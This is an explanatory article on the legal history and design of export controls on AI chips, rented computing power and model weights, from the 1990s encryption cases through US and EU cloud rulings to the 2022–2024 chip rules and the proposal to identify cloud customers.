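# Controls on cross-border transfer of AI compute and model weights

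## What crosses a border when no chip is shipped

Export controls are laws that let a government ban the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries, or require a licence for it. Most developed around shipments of goods such as machine tools, chemicals and aircraft parts. Artificial intelligence partly fits that pattern, since the most capable AI models depend on specialised chips that customs officers can count. But a company abroad can also rent computing power from chips that stay where they are, or receive a finished model over the internet. Serious attempts to control these transfers began in the mid-2020s. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 combined country quotas for chips with the first control on model weights, the trained numerical parameters of an AI model. In October 2026 China proposed, in Announcement 48, to require licences for exports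 of model weights. A month later the US Remote Access Rule required licences for remote access to computing power.

### Four routes to the same capability

The oldest route is to buy the chips. The seller, the carrier and customs officers at both ends can all see the hardware cross the border. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the US regulations, also provides for checks abroad, both before a licence and after a shipment. Large groups of chips need buildings and a great deal of electricity, which a host government can measure. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). No government can easily get a chip back from a country that refuses to return it, but the chip loses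 value as newer ones overtake it, and the supplier can decline to send replacements.

Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes a simple case of renting, in which a US chip remains lawfully in an overseas data center while a customer in a restricted country logs in and uses it. Renting out raw computing capacity is called infrastructure as a service, or IaaS. The customer's data and programs travel to the chip and the results travel back, all without passing through customs. The data-center operator knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, but may not know which company is behind the customer or what the programs do. The operator can cut off access in minutes and still have all its chips, but this doesn't recover a model the customer has already trained and downloaded.

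That download is an example of the third route, the transfer of weights. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough chips to run them can use and modify the model. The weights are a file. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, the file is about a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. The sender and receiver know about the transfer, but a network operator might notice a large volume of traffic without knowing what it was. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the file, while developers of closed-weight models keep it and sell access. Neither kind of developer can recall a copy that has left its control, and the receiver can easily make more.

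In the last route, the weights stay with the developer while a user abroad sends questions to the model through an online interface (an application programming interface, or API) and receives answers. Every query passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can monitor use and close an account at once, though false names and resellers weaken that oversight. The user keeps the answers already sent, which for most purposes amount to a little text or code. But a user who collects very large numbers of answers can train another model on them, a process researchers call distillation, and so acquire part of the original model's capability without holding the weights.

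A transfer can be easy to observe but hard to reverse, or the other way around. Chips are conspicuous but hard to retrieve. Rented computing power and API access are easy to cut off, but the private company that provides them can observe their use best, and it has a commercial interest in keeping the customer. A government learns mainly what that company records or reports. Weights, once they have left, are the hardest of these transfers to observe and to reverse.

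### Measuring computing power

Officials who want to limit these transfers need a unit for measuring computation. The basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. The total number of FLOP used to train a model is a common proxy for its capability, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second.

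A cap on the number of chips slows a foreign developer, but it limits the size of a training run only if something else limits the time. An H100, a data-center chip from the American company Nvidia, performs up to 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A thousand of them running at that peak for 100 days would complete about 8.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Real training falls well short of the peak, and at 40 percent of it the total would be about 3.4 × 10²⁴. The same thousand chips would complete twice as many operations in 200 days.

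The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) changed the agency's measure of computer speed from millions of theoretical operations per second to "adjusted peak performance", in weighted trillions of operations per second. The new measure counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, which suits scientific simulation. AI training relies mostly on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so the measure misses most of what an AI chip does.

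For AI chips the United States uses total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

For the H100, the product is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Multiplying by bit length makes different number formats comparable. An H100 performs roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, but each is half as long, so the product is about the same. The regulations state the formula in multiply-and-add steps, each of which counts as two operations. If formats give different products, the highest one counts.

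Aggregate TPP is the total TPP of all the controlled chips in a group. A thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million. The Remote Access Rule sets its threshold at 12 million, or about 758 H100s; The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, put the figure at about 750. TPP measures only peak arithmetic performance. It leaves out a chip's memory and the speed of its links to other chips, both of which affect how much of that peak a large training run can use.

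### One sale, followed through

The US system for controlling AI chips is the most elaborate, and other countries' rules are easier to understand by comparison. Its main statutory basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains. The act lets the president control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of "items", meaning commodities, software and technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises that power through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

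Suppose a company in California agrees to sell 1,000 H100s to a Malaysian-owned data-center operator near Kuala Lumpur. The seller first has to establish whether the chips are "subject to the EAR". They are, because the regulations cover all items in the United States and all US-origin items wherever they are. This settles only jurisdiction, since many items subject to the EAR need no licence.

The Commerce Control List sorts controlled items into ten categories, each divided into five groups, and gives each entry a code. AI chips fall under 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. Computers built around these chips have their own entry, 4A090. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) contains the rule that simplified 3A090.

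The seller then checks the entry against the destination. A destination control is a licence requirement that depends on where the item is going. The United States sorts countries into groups for these controls, and Country Group D:5 contains the arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Since November 2026, AI chips have needed a licence for D:5, two other groups of concern and five further countries, including Malaysia, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A US-headquartered buyer in Malaysia could be exempt if the seller met reporting duties, but this buyer is Malaysian. The licence requirement can also depend on who owns the buyer. A company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau needs a licence for these chips anywhere in the world, according to Mondaq's summary of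 the rules, *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), so a Chinese firm can't avoid the requirement by ordering through a Malaysian subsidiary.

An end-use control depends on what the item will be used for after it arrives, and it can apply even where the destination alone would require no licence. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that in May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that AI chips might need a licence if the exporter knew that a model trained on them could serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in an arms-embargoed country. The new control on remote access is also an end-use control, since it depends on whom a data center will serve.

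The outcome then depends on what the exporter knows. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772* defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is so or will happen. Officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them, so the California company cannot protect itself by not asking who the data center's customers are. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that if the data center cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, the exporter must resolve that red flag before going ahead.

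The seller might not have to apply if the sale qualifies for a licence exception, a standing permission to export without an individual licence if the transaction meets stated conditions. As of April 2024, two exceptions covered certain advanced chips for uses outside data centers. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) explains that one required the exporter to notify BIS and wait 25 days, while the other required no notice. Neither would cover H100s for a data center, so the seller applies for a licence. According to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile, the application has to include a purchase order and the total aggregate TPP, and BIS will generally license no more than the quantity on the order.

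The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides licence applications under a published review policy. A presumption of denial means BIS will refuse a licence unless the applicant overcomes that presumption, and a presumption of approval means the reverse. Case-by-case review has no presumption either way, so it gives officials the most discretion and applicants the least certainty. In October 2023 BIS adopted a presumption of denial for AI chips going to D:5 countries and Macau, and a presumption of approval for most other destinations that needed a licence. For the 2026 remote-access control, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) provides for case-by-case review.

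If BIS approves, the chips remain subject to US law after they arrive. If the Malaysian operator sends them on to Vietnam, that is a reexport. If it sells them to another firm in Kuala Lumpur or puts them to a different end use, that is an in-country transfer, although nothing has crossed a border. Either step may need its own authorisation.

A further rule covers technology and source code, because people can carry them in their heads. DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, following the regulations, defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, in any form, tangible or intangible. When the California company shows controlled technology to a foreign national in its own office, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is usually called a "deemed export". The rule does not cover object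 code, the machine-readable form of a program.

US law can still apply if the chips go straight from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia without ever entering the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item falls under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* fairly calls this "a pretty long reach for jurisdiction". As of August 2026, the version of the rule for advanced chips applied to shipments to any location in the world. Few leading chips fall outside the rule, because the factories that make them depend heavily on American design software and equipment.

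Rented computing power fell outside these controls because an export requires the transfer of an item, and a customer who logs in to a distant chip receives no chip, software or technology. The transfer need not be physical. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define "export" to include a "transmission" out of the country in any manner, so emailing a controlled file can be an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the Bureau of Industry and Security that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR".

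### How much, in return for what, and under whose controls

A government that controls one of the four routes must decide how much to allow through it. Export law has long used quantity limits. For example, a foreign-made commodity with US parts falls outside US jurisdiction if controlled US content makes up 25 percent or less of its value, except for a few countries and a list of sensitive products. Such limits assume that a small amount does little harm. This is at least arguable for chips, since a hundred H100s can train far less in a year than ten thousand can. It is false for weights, because a single copy transfers the whole model.

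Governments also have to decide what to ask for in return. They can make a transfer conditional on secure data centers, regular reports, matching export controls, investment or payment. Only some of these conditions reduce the risk of the transfer. A security standard at the receiving data center makes theft of the weights less likely, whereas a payment gives the licensing state a reason to approve the transfer without reducing the risk.

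The remaining choice is whose controls apply when two countries both have a claim. Under US law, both countries' controls apply by default, so complying with either the EAR or foreign law does not exempt anyone from the other. One of the narrow exceptions concerns a class of chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security asserts jurisdiction over foreign-made machines in this class if they contain any controlled US content and will be used to make advanced chips, unless the country that first exports the machine has it on its own control list. Japan listed equipment of this kind in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024. This exception was possible because each government could list the same machine, which is much harder to do with an hour of rented computing power.

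## 1990s to 2021: how export law came to treat software, publication and cloud services

In the 1990s the US government tried to license the export of encryption software, which, like model weights, anyone with the file could copy. Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The State Department treated it as a munition, under the regulations it applies to weapons, because, as one of its officials told a court, the spread of such products would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to keep information from the United States. In December 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Export Administration, the predecessor of BIS, administered the EAR.

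Encryption was still treated more strictly than other software. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described the differences in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The EAR exempted software that was publicly available, came from fundamental research or was already on sale from foreign sources, but these exemptions did not cover encryption. Posting an encryption program on a website counted as an export unless the person took precautions to keep foreign users out. Source code could be exported freely in a printed book but needed a licence on a floppy disk. Officials judged applications case by case, and the only test was whether the export was consistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or refer the matter to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

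### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption method called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. He built it around a one-way hash function, whose output does not reveal its input. The government did not restrict the export of hash functions, and Bernstein wanted to show how easily one could be turned into an encryption system. His source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export the code, a set of instructions in English and his academic paper, though it dropped its claim over the paper after he sued.

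In May 1999 a three-judge panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority held that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking, and that it violated the First Amendment. The majority treated source code as expressive because programmers write it for other people to read. A computer can't run source code until another program translates it into object code. The majority gave no opinion on object code and said that much software is surely not expressive. Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought exporting encryption code was closer to conduct than to speech, because most people who receive it want to use it and very few want to read it.

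In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the trial court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, and the litigation continued into 2003.

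Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department decided that four of his five programs needed a licence. It let him export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code but said an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court reasoned that code is protected regardless of what it can do, but that judges should consider what it can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that the regulation would reduce it. The court accepted that national security can outweigh protected speech, and it sent the case back to the lower court because the export rules had changed.

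So neither appeal produced a lasting decision on whether the controls were lawful. When lawyers began to ask in 2025 and 2026 whether model weights are speech, nobody had settled how far the reasoning applied beyond source code.

The relaxation came from the agencies. An interim rule of January 2000 loosened the oversight of open-source encryption, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) followed as a final rule in October. According to a later chart from the Bureau of Industry and Security, companies could export "retail" encryption products, after a review, to private and government users everywhere except Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. The Bureau's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) eased the requirements again for products of lesser security concern. Mass-market encryption software that would otherwise count as publicly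 available is still subject to the EAR until its exporter has met the classification requirements.

### Did the encryption controls fail?

There is a good case that export controls on encryption did little to stop its spread while burdening people who tried to comply. Snuffle showed that a competent student could build an encryption system from uncontrolled parts. The foreign-availability exception did not apply to encryption, so an American exporter could need a licence for something a customer could already get elsewhere. Philip Zimmermann was criminally investigated for publishing encryption software on the internet, but prosecuting him could not have retrieved the copies. Junger said he had censored his own publications for fear of breaking the rules, and software vendors told the National Research Council in 1996 that they had reason not to criticise the licensing process openly.

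The other view is that the controls delayed the spread of encryption. The Ninth Circuit described the government's interest as "halting or slowing" that spread, and slowing it is much easier than halting it. Nelson's dissent, although he was making a different point, suggests how the delay might have worked. Few people can use a page of code, and most want a working product. If the large American software companies could not freely sell strong encryption abroad, many foreign users would probably have gone without it for some years after specialists had it, and intelligence agencies could have kept reading their messages.

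Neither court's opinion contains evidence of how long the controls delayed anyone, so the second view rests on a plausible mechanism rather than a measurement. The two views also concern different targets. The controls had little chance of keeping encryption from a foreign government with its own mathematicians, but a better chance of delaying its use by people who used whatever came with their computers. A licensing rule for a copyable good mainly affects companies that want to sell openly, and it does very little once a copy is circulating. Model weights are better suited to control than encryption in one respect, because reproducing the weights of a leading model takes a large training run, whereas anyone who understood the published mathematics could write an encryption program. A government therefore has more reason to guard the first copy of the weights, although it is no better able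 to recover them once they have been copied.

### Published information

Posting most other software online, by contrast, takes it outside the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) restated this principle in section 734.7. Unclassified technology or software is "published" once it is available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. A library copy, a talk at an open conference or a file on a public website can be enough. The exclusion also covers a manuscript sent to a foreign co-author or journal editor with the intention of publishing it. A neighbouring section excludes technology and software that come from fundamental research, provided the researchers intend to publish and have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

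A company that emails a controlled program to one customer in Beijing may need a licence. If it posts the same program on a public website, it needs no licence, even though anyone in Beijing can download it. The developer therefore decides, in effect, whether export law applies. During the consultation on the 2016 rule, one commenter called internet posting a "loophole", because the site might be obscure and the file might stay up only briefly, and another warned of deliberate abuse. BIS confirmed the exclusion anyway. It also agreed with a commenter that the definition does not deal with information posted by someone other than its rightful owner, and said that other laws cover such cases.

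BIS refused to extend the exclusion for fundamental research to commodities, so it does not cover a university's prototype chip. Certain published encryption software also remains subject to the EAR, under a rule left over from the 1990s.

### The cloud opinions

Publishing a file takes it outside the scope of export law, even though anyone can then receive it. Rented computing power also stayed outside the law, but because the provider ships nothing to the user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) took this position in a January 2009 opinion to an unnamed company. If the provider sent the customer non-public software or manuals for using the service, those could still be exports.

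BIS kept one restriction on services. A US person needs a licence for work that he or she knows will directly assist missile programmes in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. The restriction also covered cloud providers, but the company had told BIS that it could not see what programs its customers ran, and a provider in that position will seldom know enough to need a licence. BIS added that providers did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

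In the same opinion, BIS also considered who exports the results that a customer takes away. Under the EAR, an exporter is a person in the United States with the authority to control the sending of an item abroad. BIS said the provider would not normally be the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit from sending the results. It added that the customer could not be the exporter either, since the customer was not in the United States, but it did not say who the exporter was.

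In the same 2009 opinion, BIS also narrowed an existing restriction on remote use. One licence exception allowed exports of certain powerful computers on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not gain access to them, "either physically or computationally". The company pointed out that a cloud moves work among many machines, so it could not tell which one a given user was on. BIS accepted this and decided that the condition did not apply where individual access was impossible to distinguish.

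In 2011 BIS extended the reasoning to a cloud provider's own staff, concluding that it did not need deemed-export licences for foreign IT employees who could access customers' controlled data (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) observed that the opinions left cloud users responsible for compliance.

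The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed cloud software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). It considered foreign customers who send data to a program on an American server and get the processed data back, without downloading the program. BIS concluded that no software had been exported, even if it was encryption software used by foreign government customers who might have needed a licence to receive a copy. The Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* called this view "literalist", because the customer uses the program just as if it were installed at home, apart from a slight delay. The objection is strong if the concern is what the customer can do. But using a program still differs from having a copy, because the provider can end the use at any time.

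Latham & Watkins note that the opinions dealt with particular facts and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules. But the principle behind them was general. BIS repeated in the 2016 rule that the EAR do not control services as such, apart from two narrow provisions. Latham & Watkins also point out that when BIS began restricting shipments of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, customers there could generally still use such chips remotely.

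### Encrypted files

Companies that used the cloud had a different problem. As the Export Law Blog explained in 2010, a US company that stored controlled technology on a server abroad had exported it, even if nobody there ever opened the file, and some providers would not say where their servers were. The 2016 rule, in force from 1 September of that year, dealt with this in section 734.18(a)(5). Sending, taking or storing technology or software is not an export if the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* conditions are all met:

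- The material is unclassified.
- It has end-to-end encryption, so that it is never in readable form between the sender and the intended recipient, and no third party has the means to decrypt it.
- The encryption complies with FIPS 140-2, a US government standard, or its successors, together with related official guidance, or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores the material in a Country Group D:5 country. Data merely passing through on the internet do not count as stored.

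BIS adjusted the conditions after hearing from companies. Many of them decrypt and re-encrypt data inside their own systems, for example to scan for viruses, and BIS allowed this within a "security boundary" in a single country. The data must therefore be encrypted before crossing any border. BIS rejected requests to accept any "commercially reasonable" encryption.

Under section 734.19, handing over a password or decryption key requires the same authorisation as handing over the technology it protects, if the person knows that this will release the technology without a required licence. When a hacker breaks into a database, BIS holds the hacker, not the victim, responsible for the release. The State Department's rules for military technical data contain a similar provision.

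A US company could now keep an encrypted copy of a controlled program on a server in Ireland without exporting it, and would export it only by giving someone the means to read it. Under BIS's rules, whether a file had been exported now depended mainly on access rather than location. BIS did not apply this approach to chips, so a foreign customer's access to them still had no legal effect.

### The European approach

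European law also counts electronic transmission as export. *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009) stated that sending software and technology abroad electronically should be controlled. Its replacement, Regulation 2021/821, governs dual-use items, meaning those with both civil and military uses. Its definition of export, reproduced by EU Monitor, includes transmitting software or technology by email "or any other electronic means".

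That much resembles American law, but the two differ on files that a company uploads to a cloud. In the preamble to the regulation, the European Union (2021) called for general or global licences, or harmonised interpretations, to reduce the burden of such transmissions. Under the American approach, a properly encrypted upload is not an export, whereas a general licence would treat it as an export that the government permits in advance.

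Governments were slow to agree on how export controls apply to cloud services. SIPRI (2018), the Stockholm peace research institute, found that cloud computing raised difficult questions about whether and when controls on software transfers should apply. SIPRI also reports that BAFA, Germany's licensing authority, treats uploading controlled software to a server outside the EU as enough to require a licence. Britain, by then outside the EU, based its guidance on the locations of the sender and intended recipient, regardless of where the server is, according to Baker McKenzie (2021). A German company backing up its own controlled software to a server in Virginia might need a licence, while a British company doing the same for staff in London would not.

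Software used in the cloud raised the same difficulty. The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2021) asked the EU to declare, as the United States and Britain had, that providing such software is not an export. In *Export controls in the context of cloud computing* (2025), AmCham EU was still asking the European Commission to clarify what counts as an export in the cloud and who the exporter is. DIGITALEUROPE's *Proposed guidelines on export controls for intangible technology transfers* (2025) would treat the user who controls the passwords and keys as the exporter, not the provider. Both groups represent companies that would gain from a lighter rule, but SIPRI describes the same uncertainty.

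These disputes all concern software and technology. A European provider that rents out raw computing power transmits neither to its customer, so the EU definition seems not to cover this service, the same gap that BIS had recognised in 2009.

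## 2022 to 2024: chips are controlled and computing power is rented abroad

In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence for exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule added entries 3A090 and 4A090 to the control list, and BIS said it would review most applications with a presumption of denial. BIS explained in the Federal Register that China was using advanced computing to design weapons, speed up military planning and monitor its own citizens.

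A chip needed a licence if it was going to China or changing hands there, whether the buyer was military or civilian. BIS tied the requirement to the destination because, it said, China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which encourages companies and the armed forces to share technology, made it harder to tell which goods were meant for a restricted use.

The same rule required a licence for certain goods meant for a supercomputer in China. This worked as a kind of quantity limit, because a system counted as a supercomputer only above a set threshold. One commenter objected that a Chinese operator could buy a system below the threshold and quietly enlarge it later with parts from other suppliers. Exporters would then be able to rely little on a customer's statement at the time of sale, and might have to keep checking every computer installation in China, whatever its size.

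Neither control covered Chinese companies' operations abroad. Unless BIS had blacklisted it by name, a Chinese company could have chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore or rent time on chips that somebody else owned. Another commenter warned BIS that Chinese users could move their work to rented computers in other countries, possibly including the United States, and that even governments that coordinate their export controls with Washington might allow it. The commenter asked how BIS reconciled this with its 2009 and 2011 opinions on cloud computing.

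### October 2023: the licence follows the headquarters

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) answered these comments and rewrote the chip controls. It had learned that some chips below the 2022 limits were nearly as good for training AI models as the restricted ones. From 17 November 2023 the rule covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, less than a third of an H100's. It also covered data-center chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their "performance density" (TPP divided by chip area) was at least 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could have matched one H100 with about ten smaller chips.

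BIS had found that chips could reach China through third countries, so it also extended the licence requirement to dozens of countries that it associated with security or missile-proliferation risks, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It left out close partners. BIS expected to approve applications for most of these countries, so the main effect was that it would learn who the buyer was before the chips shipped.

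In the rest of the world, including Malaysia, an exporter still needed no licence for most customers. It did need one if it knew the chips were "for an entity" with its own or its ultimate parent's headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. The regulation's example was a Chinese cloud provider with a data center abroad. BIS said it wanted to stop companies from setting up servers in other countries to let Chinese firms keep training their models.

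In 2024, a seller needed a licence to supply H100s to a data center in Malaysia if a Chinese AI developer owned it. If a Malaysian company owned the data center and rented every chip in it to the same developer, whether the seller needed a licence depended on who the chips were "for". That could mean the Malaysian company, which bought and kept them, or the Chinese developer, which would use them.

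BIS's stated purpose gives the broader sense some support, since the developer could train the same model either way. But its reply to the comment on renting is evidence against it. BIS said it was concerned that China might use rented computing power to undermine the controls, and that it "continues to evaluate how it may approach this through a regulatory response". It then asked the public what additional rules might be needed. BIS would have had little reason to say or ask this if it believed it had just prohibited the practice.

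*Throwing Away the Toaster* (National Law Review, 2025), by lawyers at Sheppard Mullin, drew the same conclusion from the reply. The commenter had asked about the 2022 rule, so BIS's answer does not strictly settle what the new words meant. But BIS gave that answer in the same document that introduced those words, and did not mention them. Companies could reasonably conclude that renting remained lawful, although BIS adopted the broader reading in November 2026. Members of Congress tried to settle the question with the Remote Access Security Act.

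The table shows how the rules applied to H100s and a Chinese company that BIS had not blacklisted. It omits the separate controls on weapons and military uses.

| What happens to the chips | October 2022 to November 2023 | From 17 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A seller ships them to China | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A seller ships them to the Chinese company's own data center in Malaysia | No licence | Licence needed |
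| A Malaysian-owned data center buys them and rents them to the Chinese company | No licence | No licence on the common reading |
| A Malaysian owner sends them on to China | Licence needed | Licence needed |

### Chinese companies in third-country data centers

By October 2023, BIS had evidence that Chinese companies were getting access to controlled chips abroad. It cited "credible open source reporting" that Chinese companies were buying the chips through foreign subsidiaries, and both running and using data centers outside China that contained them. It said public comments and the intelligence agencies had also informed the new rule.

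This is good evidence that the practice existed, because the officials could compare press reports with intelligence, but it does not show the scale. BIS did not name the companies or countries, give a number of chips, or claim that the companies had broken the law. As the table shows, a foreign subsidiary could generally buy these chips without a licence before November 2023, which is why BIS had to change the rule.

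The business appears to have grown. According to the National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the ranking of importers as the controls on China tightened, and observers regularly placed them among the ten largest buyers of advanced American AI chips, far higher than their economies would suggest. The article links this to a fall in demand within China, and says companies built data centers in neighbouring countries to supply computing power to Chinese customers. Some chips probably also went on to China illegally, but the article suggests there was little reason to take that risk when renting appeared to be allowed.

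The explanation is plausible, but import figures can't establish it. A chip that arrives in Malaysia might serve a Malaysian bank, a customer of an American cloud company or a Chinese AI developer, or a trader might send it somewhere else. There was certainly other demand. The *Toaster* article reports that large AI infrastructure companies were building or had built data centers in Malaysia, India and Brazil, and that they lobbied against the AI Diffusion Rule because it restricted those projects.

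The 2026 article also names no Chinese tenant and gives no count of chips in Chinese use. It is a law firm's commentary on a new regulation and is not based on tracing hardware. Together with BIS's statement, it is fairly strong evidence that Chinese companies moved some of their computing to third countries, but much weaker evidence for any estimate of how much. This is partly because lawful rentals are harder to detect than smuggled chips, which may turn up in customs inspections. The data center keeps the rental records, and the chip rules did not require it to show them to the US government.

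### The 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department published the first proposed remedy, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). This draft rule covered American companies that rent out computing capacity, and it would have given the US government some of those records. It was separate from the EAR and did not treat renting as an export.

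In response to cyberattacks, President Trump had ordered the Commerce Department on 19 January 2021 to make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreigners who opened accounts (Arnold & Porter, 2024). The department consulted on the plan that September (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) but had not made a rule when President Biden issued his executive order on AI in October 2023. Biden's order extended the plan to foreign resellers of American cloud services and added a duty to report the training of large AI models.

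The draft would have required every American provider and its foreign resellers to have a written "customer identification program". Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024) describes this as a program to collect, verify and keep identifying information about foreign customers. Providers would also have had to tell the department how they had implemented it. Banks follow similar "know your customer" rules, which are meant to stop people from moving money under false names.

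The second duty would have required a provider to report to the government any transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). The provider would not have needed a licence or other approval to go ahead with the transaction.

The draft did not specify what size of model it covered. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition might include every sufficiently large model, whatever its purpose, because the draft left the technical parameters for the Secretary of Commerce to publish later. Leaving them open made sense because a fixed number would soon go out of date, but it meant that providers could not work out how many reports they would have to file. JD Supra (2024) noted that the draft provided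 for civil and criminal enforcement.

Providers also often cannot see what their customers' programs do, a problem BIS had accepted in 2009. The department therefore looked for outward signs. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* reports that the department asked which "red flags" should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a reportable model. An obvious candidate would be a customer who rents a very large number of AI chips and runs them without a break for weeks.

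The other main complaint was about cost. Morrison Foerster thought the identification duties would significantly burden the industry. The draft's duty to report training would have applied only to customers with very large jobs, but its identification duty would have applied to foreign customers in general. A provider would have had to verify a Portuguese design studio renting a single server as well as a Chinese AI laboratory renting thousands of chips. Such broad checks make sense for catching hackers, who may need only one server, but they are a clumsy way to find people who train large models.

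A more serious weakness for the chip controls was that the draft applied to American providers and their resellers but, as JD Supra pointed out, did not on its face cover foreign providers. The October 2023 rule clearly covered data centers with Chinese owners. Neither the draft nor that rule clearly covered a Malaysian-owned data center that bought its own American chips and rented them to a Chinese company. If the draft had become law, Chinese customers who disliked the new checks could have moved from an American cloud to a Malaysian one and used the same model of chip.

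The draft imposed no immediate obligations (Steptoe 2024), and the consultation closed on 29 April 2024. The draft had still not been finalized in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden order that had called for the report on large models. The Commerce Department had already returned to export law that month with the AI Diffusion Rule, which tried to restrict rented computing power by treating some of its uses as exports of model weights.

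### The case for supervising rentals

While the consultation was open, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued more broadly, in *Governing Through the Cloud*, for giving cloud providers this kind of role. Their subject was AI regulation in general rather than export controls, and they wanted providers to record both American and foreign customers with very large workloads. But their argument bears directly on whether a government should worry more about selling chips or about renting them out.

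Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Few developers can afford to buy these, so many rent them from cloud providers, which can therefore see and influence much of AI development. Heim and colleagues compare these providers to airlines, which governments require to check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse to board some people. Similarly, a cloud provider could protect models from theft, record how much computing power each customer used, verify what customers say about their work, and cut off those who break the rules.

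Providers already have much of the information because they need it for billing. If a customer rents 2,000 H100s for 60 days, the bill shows 2.88 million chip-hours. At the H100's peak speed, that allows at most about 10²⁵ 16-bit operations, which the provider can calculate without reading the customer's code. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably also use basic technical data about the hardware to tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one.

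A company that sells the same 2,000 chips knows much less about their use than a provider that rents them out. It knows how many it delivered and to whom, but not who uses them a year later, for how long or for what. It also cannot take the chips back if the buyer turns out to have lied. A provider can cut a customer off, which helps if it notices before the training is finished.

In October 2023, BIS asked for designs with built-in limits that would let a chip work with a modest number of others but not with a very large group. In its example, up to 256 AI chips could exchange data freely among themselves, but traffic with anything outside the group could not exceed one gigabyte per second in at least one direction. That would make it hard to join many groups together for one big training run, and BIS suggested that it might exempt such chips from the controls. The limit would remain after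 the sale unless someone found a way around it. However, it would not reveal who was using the chips, and it could not be tightened if it proved too generous.

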